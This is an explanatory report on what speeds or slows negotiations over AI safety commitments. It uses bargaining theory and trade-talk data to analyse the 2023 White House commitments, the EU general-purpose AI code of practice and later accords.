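# What speeds or stalls negotiations over AI safety commitments

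## What is negotiated, who negotiates, and how speed is measured

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety about a week after the idea came up. The European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) took most of a year, from summer 2024 to July 2025.

Both texts contain AI safety commitments, which are promises about how a company or state will build, test, guard and release AI systems. Many are voluntary, meaning that a developer or state publicly makes a promise about its own safety conduct and faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments have used voluntary safety commitments alongside law, and sometimes before it. Seven American companies made such commitments at the White House in July 2023. In the document setting them out, the administration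 also announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation, according to the summary in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Speed matters because AI models change within months, and parties that negotiate for two years may end up with rules for systems that nobody uses any more. But speed is a poor measure of an agreement's value, since parties can finish a text quickly when it requires very little of them.

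### The parties

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories of the 2026 accord as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Smaller developers train less capable models or build products on other companies' models. They have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for paperwork, so a duty that is minor for a frontier developer can be expensive for them.

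Governments call meetings, threaten legislation, and negotiate with one another. Several have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise ministers on the results. Civil society includes charities, campaigners and academics, who usually have no models of their own and press those who do for stronger commitments. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical specifications, which become important when a company has promised "adequate" testing and that term needs a definition.

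The number of parties varies widely. Six companies signed the White House accord. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session for the European code, including model makers, firms that build on their models, campaigners and academics, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

### What they promise, and in what form

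The negotiated texts cover much the same subjects. Testing before release means trying to make a model do harm, such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Security mainly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Incident reporting means telling a government or other developers when a system has caused damage or nearly done so. In an outside audit, someone from outside the company checks whether its safeguards work. A published risk threshold specifies how dangerous a capability must become before the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back, and is ideally written before the model exists.

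A promise on any of these subjects can be demanding or nearly empty. The seven companies of 2023 promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but PBS reported that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies also agreed "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). It is hard to see how anyone could detect a breach of that promise. The 2026 accord also provides for outside audits but gives few details of how they will work, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

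Talks over safety commitments can also include aid terms and competitive terms. Aid terms settle what help one party gives another, such as money, computing power, staff or expertise. Competitive terms change the parties' positions relative to each other, for example by limiting pace, release, market access or use. Safety promises can easily become competitive terms, since a test that takes two months may also cause a two-month delay. In September 2026, the heads of several rival developers said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identified competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles to a coordinated effort.

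The parties also have to choose what form a commitment will take. In a declaration, they state shared aims, often without saying who will do what. In a pledge, a named company or state promises particular conduct of its own. A code is longer and sets out detailed measures, sometimes under a law. Signing the European code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies must prove compliance some other way (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). A contract is enforceable in court. One form can lead to another, since a developer that has pledged an outside audit will normally sign a contract with the auditor.

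A treaty binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. The words used to describe an agreement don't always show which kind it is. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a global agreement on AI that leaders will "ratify" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Leaders at a G20 summit ordinarily adopt a declaration, although "ratify" makes the agreement sound like a treaty.

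### Six terms of bargaining

A leaking roof on a block of flats is enough to explain the vocabulary of negotiation.

The convener is the person or body that calls the parties together and runs the process. A convener does not need power over anyone. King Charles III cannot give orders to AI developers, but in September 2026 he brought leading figures from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss common principles. Andrew Rogoyski, an AI specialist at the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI, told AP that the King could attract them partly because of royal glamour and partly because Britain is outside the contest between the United States and China.

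A mandate is the set of limits within which a negotiator may agree without asking superiors again. For example, a buyer might be told to spend up to £2,000 and to call if the price is higher. A developer's head of policy might be free to promise a test but not a delayed release, and would then have to consult the chief executive or the board about each new demand outside that mandate.

Decision rights are rules, set in advance, on who may settle, approve or block a text. For example, a lease might let two-thirds of the owners approve a repair. The European Commission (2024) published the decision rights for the European code in its invitation to take part. Independent chairs would combine the participants' submissions, the EU's AI Office and AI Board would assess the result, and the Commission could then approve it.

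A single negotiating text is one draft, kept by one drafter, that all parties comment on instead of proposing rival drafts. The chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice worked this way, and the European Commission published their first draft in November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024).

A fallback is what a party gets if the talks fail. If the owners of a building can't agree on fixing a leaking roof, the top-floor owner has to live with the leak, while the ground-floor owner stays dry, at least for a while, and so has less reason to compromise. Model makers in the European talks knew that if the code proved inadequate, the European Commission would write common rules itself. Rival developers who negotiate among themselves often have a milder fallback, which is to carry on as before.

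An opt-in agreement takes effect for whoever signs, so no single refusal blocks it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign, and the other companies went ahead. The drawback is that a company that stays out has no obligations under the agreement.

### Three clocks

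The length of a negotiation depends on which event marks its end. Three measures of length are useful, and all start at the first documented step towards a text, such as a dated draft, an invitation or a recorded meeting.

The speed of a negotiation can be measured in three ways. The first is the time to conclusion, when the parties sign or adopt the text. The second is the time until the text, or a later document that fills it in, has dates and duties, so that an outsider can tell who owes what and by when. The third is the time to delivery, when the signatories have done what they promised.

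Suppose four imaginary developers decide to let outsiders test their models.

| Day | What happens | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One chief executive emails a half-page draft to three rivals | All three start |
| 8 | All four firms promise that outside experts will test their strongest models before release | First stops at 8 days |
| 190 | Their staff agree which models count, what testers may see, and a deadline of day 365 | Second stops at 190 days |
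| 365 | Two firms have met the deadline; the other two are still arguing with testers over confidentiality | Third still running |
| 610 | The last of the four releases a model that outsiders tested first | Third stops at 610 days |

The four rivals reached a deal in just over a week, but it took twenty months to get the models tested. The firms left the hard questions (which models, which testers, how much access) for after the signature. Had they settled these first, the first clock might have read 190 days, and the third might not have changed. A slow signature can therefore mean either that the parties did the difficult bargaining early or that they were stuck, and the first clock alone doesn't distinguish the two.

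The White House accord looks like the imaginary case so far. Its signatories and US officials set the first dates on 3 December 2026, about nine weeks after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the January date. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them.

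The AI Act itself set much of the timetable for the European code. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the experts delivered the final code. The European Commission gave its AI Office power to enforce those rules one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. These enforcement dates mark when an authority can act against a company, but they are not evidence that any company has met its commitments.

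Delivery is the hardest of the three to time. A developer that promises to test every new model never finishes, so the sensible measure is how many signatories had complied by a given date. Some promises describe what a company already does. These count as delivered on the day of signing, which looks impressively fast even though the company has changed nothing.

### Limits of the evidence

There are few negotiations to compare, and they differ in almost every respect. The White House accord was quick, but it was also short, voluntary and opt-in, and the companies had a scheduled meeting with the president as a deadline. Nobody can rerun the talks with one of those features removed, so any claim about which of them made the accord quick is partly a judgement.

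Most of the bargaining also happens in private. Developers met the European chairs under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the European Commission promised the other participants only high-level minutes. After the King's meeting at Dumfries House, talks continued in confidence until early December, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that facilitated them. This secrecy obscures the dates as well as the details. AGORA lists the White House commitments of 2023 as proposed and enacted on the same day, 21 July, which would put their time to conclusion at zero, although the seven companies and the government must have talked before then.

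Inside accounts, where they exist, can rest on a single unnamed person. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the 2026 accord to a state dinner the week before the signing, citing "a source familiar". NDTV retold Gold's story, so the two articles count as one source. Gold writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about the pact at the dinner, while Stan, citing reports, writes that he pitched it there. The difference affects when the negotiation is taken to have started, because a pitch could count as a first step towards a text, but if Zuckerberg was only thinking about the pact, the start would be later.

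Even a public process can have several plausible starting dates. For the GPAI Code of Practice, the European Commission opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August, and the opening session took place on 30 September. The code was published on 10 July 2025, 345 days after the call and 283 days after the opening session. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), but neither figure shows this.

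The Dumfries House Principles are harder to date because the sources disagree about when negotiations began and whether anyone signed. The Ditchley Foundation dates the work from the September meeting; LaCasse, writing on 4 December, says negotiations began "two months ago", or in early October. LaCasse also cites a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others are signatories, but Ditchley's announcement lists no signatories, only companies whose people took part. If nobody signed, the first clock has to stop at publication, and it is unclear whose conduct the third clock would measure. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) raises a similar doubt, because the archive marks the text as not finalised even though companies had announced it at a summit that May. In such cases, it is more honest to give a range of dates than to choose one.

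The most serious gap in the evidence is unreported failures. Companies announce agreements but have little reason to disclose talks that failed. Known cases therefore overrepresent successes, and probably fast agreements, since longer talks have more time to fail without being reported. A feature found in every quick agreement, such as a single drafter or a famous convener, may have been just as common in talks that produced nothing.

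## Why bargaining takes time: what negotiation research has found

There are few negotiations over AI safety to compare, so it helps to know what delays older kinds of bargaining. Economists and political scientists have studied talks over trade, arms, pollution and borders for decades, and some have measured how long the talks took.

### The arithmetic of consent

Some delay comes simply from the number of parties. Suppose a drafter circulates a text and each party accepts it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all n parties must accept, the chance of success is 0.9^n. After a refusal, the drafter writes a new version and everyone decides afresh, so the expected number of rounds is 1/0.9^n.

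| Parties | Chance that each accepts | Chance that all accept | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 19.1 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.4 |

If a round takes a month, seven parties need about two months and 28 parties need more than a year and a half, even though each party is 90% likely to approve any given draft. In the last row, the sixteen parties finish almost four times as fast because the drafter has weakened the commitments until hardly anyone objects.

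An opt-in agreement avoids the problem. If each of sixteen parties has the original 0.9 probability of accepting, about fourteen sign the first draft and nobody waits for a second draft. But the two that don't sign may be the ones whose conduct matters most.

The independence assumption fails in several ways. Parties watch one another, and if all sixteen copy the same leader, the chance of success in a round rises from 0.19 to 0.9. But imitation can hurt an opt-in agreement, because if a company will sign only if its main rival does, the rival's refusal means that neither signs.

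The rounds are also not independent. A competent drafter fixes what people complained about, which makes agreement more likely in the next round. But a party that dislikes the whole purpose of the text will refuse every version. If each of sixteen parties had a one-in-ten chance of holding such a fixed objection, the chance that they never agreed would be 81%.

The arithmetic also leaves out strategy. A party that knows the others need its signature may refuse a draft it likes, hoping for a better one.

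### Why rational parties might agree at once

It is not obvious that holding out should work. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two parties divide something worth 1. A proposes a split and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B proposes the next split, and they go on alternating for as long as it takes. Delay costs them both. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction of the same gain now, and this fraction, the discount factor, is higher for a more patient party. Writing the two factors as δA and δB, Rubinstein showed that A's opening offer gives A this share:

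A's share = (1 − δB) / (1 − δA × δB)

Suppose A's factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8. A proposes to keep 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, and leaves B 29%. If B refused and made the next proposal, B would get about 36% by the same reasoning. But 36% next round is worth only 0.8 × 36%, or about 29%, to B today. B gains nothing by refusing, so B accepts and the talks end in the first round.

Patience and the right to make the first offer therefore affect who gets what, but they don't cause delay, because the parties can work out in advance how the haggling would go and agree immediately.

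This works only if each side knows how much the other loses by waiting, and real negotiators have reasons to hide that. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* explains how waiting can then reveal what a negotiator stands to lose. A seller who places a low value on the goods expects to gain a lot from a sale and is eager to close, while one who values them highly loses little by waiting. Any seller can claim to value the goods highly, so the buyer pays attention to how long the seller holds out. Similarly, a developer may complain that outside testing would be ruinously expensive, and the other parties may believe it only after the developer has gone months without signing.

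### A long future cuts both ways

Before the 1990s, many scholars of international cooperation worried mostly about cheating. They argued that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, so this expectation should make cooperation easier. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted the point about cheating but added that states must first choose which agreement to enforce, and that expecting a long future together makes this choice harder.

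His model has two stages. In the first, two states bargain over two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for its favourite, and the first to give in gets the deal it likes less. While they hold out, the lack of an agreement harms both. In the second stage, after they settle, each can gain for a while by secretly breaking the deal. When the other side notices, cooperation ends for good.

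A state keeps its promise in the second stage if

r × Δ ≤ ln [(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ is the time a violation goes unnoticed, a is what it earns per year by cheating, c is its yearly cost when cooperation has collapsed, and z is its yearly benefit from the deal. Both states have to meet this condition. A state that cares more about the future has a lower r. If r halves, the deal can survive even when violations go unnoticed for twice as long.

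In the first stage, a low r does damage. Where the states don't settle immediately, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. In Fearon's example, winning the contest is 20% better than losing it and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states have about a 63% chance of settling within a year. If they discount by only 5%, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of settling within one falls to about 39%. Holding out brings a larger gain because the later years of the better deal count for more, and another month of waiting seems a small loss.

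The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can compromise between the two, and Fearon acknowledges that theory then gives no clear answer about how the harm from delay affects the time to agreement. When delay does the parties less harm, some models with hidden information predict faster agreement and others predict slower agreement. He defends his model on the grounds that real talks often look like waiting contests anyway, perhaps because leaders have to rebuild support at home each time they change an offer.

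Trade history gives Fearon some support. In the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of 1964 to 1967, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American president's negotiating authority was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon also points to a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued against giving up the advantage in the arms race. Dulles thought the United States would benefit from waiting because the Soviet economy could not keep up.

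If a long future makes parties bargain harder, as Fearon's theory holds, agreements with an end date should be quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested this in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of international agreements from different fields. They found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were short-term for other reasons. The result fits Fearon's theory well, but negotiators choose the end date themselves. They may add one because the subject is minor, and minor subjects are quick to settle anyway.

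Fearon's most useful point for safety commitments is that states have little reason to fight over a deal's wording if they expect that nobody will be able to enforce it. They may sign something vague for political purposes, or not bargain at all. Slow, serious bargaining is therefore often a sign that the parties expect the text to bind them. American and Soviet negotiators made little progress on arms control in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Their first serious success, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, covered nuclear explosions that each side could detect from a distance.

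### The second table

Fearon treats each state as if it were one person. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, argued that a negotiator bargains at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the legislators, officials and interest groups at home whose support the negotiator needs before an agreement can take effect. Putnam calls their approval ratification, even if it involves no formal vote, and calls the range of agreements they would approve the win-set. Two sides can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

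Suppose a government wants outside experts to have at least 30 days with a new model before its release, and a developer's board will accept up to 60. Both sides could approve any period between 30 and 60 days. If the board lowers its limit to 40, the company's negotiator can honestly refuse 50, and the result moves in the company's favour. If the board lowers it to 20, the two sides can't agree. A tight mandate therefore helps in bargaining until it makes a deal impossible, and the board may not know where that point is.

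American diplomats used their constraints in this way during the Panama Canal negotiations by reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a negotiator who needs approval from others at home is also a less reliable partner. In the Kennedy Round, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when negotiators break a promise because people at home won't let them keep it.

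The win-set is smaller when the people who have to approve the deal have a comfortable fallback. Publicity can also shrink it by drawing in groups that don't much mind if the talks collapse, which is one reason diplomats value secrecy.

Disagreement among the people a negotiator represents can make a deal easier to reach. Putnam imagines two possible agreements, A and B. Of the people at home, 45% want A and would prefer no deal to B, while another 45% want B and would prefer no deal to A. The remaining 10% like B best but would take A over no deal. Each agreement would then win 55% in a vote against no deal, so the negotiator could accept either. If 90% wanted A and rejected B, only A would pass. By the same logic, a developer whose safety and product teams disagree might be able to accept a wider range of agreements than one whose teams are united.

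### The least willing party

Putnam and Fearon explain why parties may not reach agreement. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal focused more on how much an agreement contains. In 1980 he proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". If all significant parties have to consent, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) lists his assumptions, which are that every party's consent is necessary, that the parties act rationally, and that each cares only about its own gains and losses.

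Underdal's law also has implications for speed, although he did not present it that way. The parties can sign quickly at the level that the most reluctant of them already accepts, as with the weakened text in the consent arithmetic. Or they can spend months trying to move that party with arguments, payments or pressure.

In 1998 Underdal limited the law to parties whose participation the others need. A reluctant party has no veto if the rest can go ahead without it, as they can with an opt-in agreement. Hovi and Sprinz describe further exceptions, including majority voting and cases where the most reluctant party gives way. In the 1980s, the European Community's governments negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants that required unanimous approval, and Britain was the least willing to agree. Other members compensated Britain's allies until it had no allies left, and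 Britain then made concessions even though it could have blocked the directive.

They also point out that the advantage can shift to the most enthusiastic party after adoption. If everyone must consent to a change and the existing rules stay in force until then, that party can stop the others from weakening the rules. Voluntary safety promises lack this protection, because a developer can usually withdraw its own promise without anyone else's consent.

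### Ripe moments and single texts

The American scholar I. William Zartman argued that parties start to negotiate seriously when a conflict is "ripe", meaning that both sides feel trapped in a painful deadlock that neither can win, and both believe that a negotiated way out may exist. Like Fearon's waiting costs, this deadlock makes settlement more attractive by making the alternative worse. Zartman puts more weight on perception, since a stalemate won't push the parties to negotiate unless they feel it.

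A fair test of whether a moment was ripe needs evidence from before the outcome that the parties felt stuck, because it is easy to call a moment ripe after the talks have succeeded. The idea is also harder to apply to AI than to war. Armies in a stalemate are harmed by it themselves, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people outside the talks. A developer with rising sales and no accidents may not feel deadlocked.

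The best-known use of a single negotiating text came at Camp David in September 1978, when President Jimmy Carter hosted Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. The American mediators wrote a draft, asked each side what was wrong with it, then revised it and asked again. Roger Fisher and William Ury, in *Getting to Yes* (1981), count about 23 drafts in thirteen days.

With two parties, working from a single mediator's draft helps mainly because criticising a draft is easier than making a concession. Neither leader had to abandon a text of his own. With more parties, it also saves work. If sixteen parties each write a draft, there are 120 pairs to compare and reconcile, while a single draft produces sixteen sets of comments.

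The drafting method was only one reason for the quick result at Camp David. The leaders were isolated from the press and could make decisions on the spot, and their host could offer money and assign blame. The result was also incomplete, because Sadat and Begin signed two frameworks for later negotiation. Egypt and Israel turned one into a peace treaty about six months later, but the parties never carried out the one on Palestinian self-government as written.

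### What happens when researchers time the talks

Statistical studies can compare many more negotiations than a historian could follow in detail. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and when they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

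To separate the influences on this gap, Moser and Rose used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that unfinished talks will conclude at any given moment. Doubling the number of parties lowers that chance by about 36% (the coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties was −0.642). Talks between countries from different regions had about half the chance of those within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, although these estimates were weaker.

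Adding parties does make an agreement harder to conclude, but by less than the consent arithmetic implies. Going from seven parties to 28 lowers the chance of conclusion by 89% in the arithmetic, and by about 59% if the trade estimate is extended that far. The arithmetic probably exaggerates because parties in real talks form blocs, follow leaders and learn from earlier drafts. The trade estimate is also limited, because Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments signed and not talks that collapsed.

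They also looked at whether countries that already exported a lot to one another agreed faster, as they might if they had more to lose from delay. They found no effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

World trade rounds have also tended to take longer with more participants, though not always. According to figures that Moser and Rose compiled, 23 participants finished the Geneva Round of 1947 in six months, while 123 participants needed 91 months for the Uruguay Round. But the Torquay Round, with 38 participants, took seven months, and the later Dillon Round, with only 26, took 22. The number of parties can't explain that difference. The subject of the talks also matters, and *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* suggests one reason. Removing trade barriers other than tariffs often interferes with national policies, so governments may be more sensitive about it. Safety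 rules that affect a company's release schedule could provoke similar resistance.

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements on trade and other subjects. She examined the number of parties, the planned duration of the agreement, and the role of international and non-governmental organisations. She found that the length of the talks depends on whether a non-state actor makes the first proposal. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, by Gilligan and Simonelli, introduced a dataset that records who made the first proposal, the number of states and the length of the talks for 170 agreements. It is also easy to establish who wrote the first draft of an AI agreement, but harder to interpret what that means for the talks. States may leave the first draft to an outside organisation because the subject is technical, or because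 they already know that they disagree.

### Predictions for the AI cases

Several of these ideas suggest that talks in which everyone has to consent should slow down as parties join, and that opt-in talks should slow down much less. They also suggest that texts finished unusually fast should contain duties that the least willing signatory already performs, or duties that nobody can check. If a demanding, easily checked text is finished quickly, something else must have helped, such as a strong convener or parties that already agreed.

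On other questions, the theories lead to different expectations.

| Question | One answer | A competing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do parties that expect to deal with each other for years agree sooner? | Yes, because they can punish cheating (the older theory of cooperation) | Often not, because good terms are worth a longer wait (Fearon) |
| Do parties that know each other's position well agree sooner? | Yes, at once (Rubinstein) | Not always, since each may still wait for the other to give in (Fearon) |
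| Does a higher cost of delay bring agreement forward? | It changes the terms but not the timing (Rubinstein) | Yes, it shortens the wait (Fearon) or brings the parties to the table (Zartman) |
| Why do parties settle for a weak text? | An indispensable party wanted no more, so the text should become stronger if the others can proceed without it (Underdal) | Nobody could check compliance, so the text should stay weak until monitoring improves (Fearon) |

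The frontier developers are a good test of the first two questions. They are few, they know a lot about one another's technology, and they expect to compete for years. Rubinstein's reasoning implies that they should settle quickly, but Fearon's model implies that they have reason to hold out whenever a term would affect their relative positions for a long time.

Putnam's argument implies that chief executives and heads of government who can commit their organisations on the spot should reach agreement faster than delegates who have to seek approval. But these leaders should also find it harder to refuse a demand by blaming someone else. If their organisations have not really agreed, problems should appear later, when staff or legislators fail to do what the leader promised.

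Deadlines should help only when missing them has serious consequences. The trade negotiators of the 1960s moved when the American president was about to lose his authority to sign, while their self-imposed deadlines had little effect. The experts who wrote the European code missed their May 2025 deadline but finished before the AI Act's rules began to apply in August. If this explanation is right, the August date should have put more pressure on the drafting than the May deadline.

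## The White House commitments of July 2023

The American government took eleven weeks to secure the first major set of safety commitments from AI companies. Officials and journalists have described the talks in some detail, but the companies have not, so the government's side is easier to reconstruct.

### From four companies to sixteen

The talks began on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to evaluate those systems, and how to secure them against attack. The final commitments covered all three subjects. President Joe Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about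 AI risks* (2023).

In the official summary, the executives promised only to keep talking. But according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules. The White House also hosted another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. On 9 June, Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that the two sides were working on commitments and would announce them "relatively shortly" (*AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2023).

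Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the commitments on 21 July, 78 days after the first meeting, missing the one-month target. Shivaram (2023) reported for NPR that the companies had worked on them with the White House for ten weeks, which would put the start about a week after the meeting.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

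### Who wrote the text and who could approve it

Reed's office kept the draft, and the profile describes his staff working with the companies to "cobble together" a document of what the firms might agree to. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described a larger role for the companies on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. He said that officials worked with them on the commitments and that the companies "came back in July" with the result. On either account, the companies helped write their own commitments.

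The government could approve the commitments easily. Biden and Zients had put Reed in charge of AI strategy, and the text contained no government promises, so neither Congress nor any federal agency had to accept a new duty. Approval was harder for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier 73-page set of principles that Reed also oversaw. It spent months in the White House's approval process before its release in October 2022. It was also voluntary, but it covered matters such as police use of AI, in which parts of the government had their own interests.

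It is less clear who had the authority to agree for the companies. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reports that on 21 July, Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives, Amazon sent the head of its cloud business, and the other four companies sent presidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the only chief executive there who had also been at the May meeting. The representatives' presence at the announcement doesn't show whether they could make commitments themselves during the talks or needed approval from a chief executive or a board.

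Officials consulted 20 other governments, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Brazil, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). China was not among them. Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, when little time remained to change the text. But Buchanan credited civil society with the idea for the commitment to publish reports on new models.

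Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that companies should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, warned that established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. The companies that signed in September fit his description of newcomers fairly well, since the eight commitments were already public when they joined. The commitments also left out several contested subjects. Axios listed privacy rights, disclosure of training data, payment for copyrighted work, and jobs.

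### What was new in the eight commitments

Nobody published a record of what each company was doing before July 2023, so deciding which commitments were new takes some judgement. The newsletter article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be following most of the commitments. The wording in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) supports that view more for some commitments than for others.

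| Promise | Existing practice | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models with staff and outside experts | Several developers already did this | A list of dangers to cover for every major release, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves |
| 2. Work towards sharing information about risks | Companies published research and met officials | Setting up or joining a forum for shared safety standards |
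| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Companies already guarded trade secrets | A programme against insider threats that covers the weights |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Some companies already paid for reports of software bugs | Extending the rewards to AI systems |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Few working tools | Watermarks or records of origin, and tools for checking them |
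| 6. Publish reports on major new models | Some developers already published them | Sections on safety tests and effects on society |
| 7. Do research on risks to society | Companies already had research and safety teams | Very little |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest problems | Companies already advertised this | Support for public education about AI |

The seventh and eighth promises required almost no new work, because a company could point to what it was already doing. The first and sixth committed all the signatories to practices that the more careful developers already followed. OpenAI, for example, had recruited outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

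The fifth promise most clearly called for something new, but it had no deadline. It covered content from systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so a company could delay using a watermark by being slow to build one. It also left out text, the main product of several signatories. Under the third promise, companies would protect model weights as well as they protected their most valuable trade secrets. That standard varied by company, so a firm with poor security could meet it without improving.

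The scope clause narrowed the commitments further. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the clause listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model then on the market and any future model no more powerful than the best of them. A company could therefore release a new system slightly weaker than GPT-4 without outside testing and still keep its commitments.

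It was also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, only a developer that overtook all its rivals would have had to do anything.

Wang and colleagues report that the White House changed the clause for the September round to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. The old wording would have made little sense for companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which were unlikely to produce a model more powerful than GPT-4. Models that the companies had already released stayed exempt.

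### Why it took only eleven weeks

Presidential attention helped the government move faster. Buchanan recalled that Biden and Zients told staff early on that they could not move at "typical government speed". Zients made the same point in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), citing the government's slowness over social media as a lesson. Both accounts come from members of the administration, which also had a political reason to hurry. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the administration wanted to be seen acting on AI while Congress debated bills. But the president's pressure on his own staff doesn't explain why seven competing companies agreed.

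The companies may have agreed because they feared something stricter. The administration was preparing an executive order, and members of Congress had introduced several bills that went further than the commitments. Axios pointed out that the voluntary promises could serve as a reason to go slow on those bills. A company that expected regulation would have found mild commitments attractive, especially ones it had helped write.

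However, Congress was not much of a threat. It had failed to pass a privacy law in 2022 after a long effort, and Reed's profile describes that failure as one reason technology policy moved to the White House. The executive order was more likely, but signing the commitments did not prevent it. Biden issued the order in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act to make developers give the government detailed results of their safety tests. Apple signed the voluntary commitments nine months later, too late to prevent the order.

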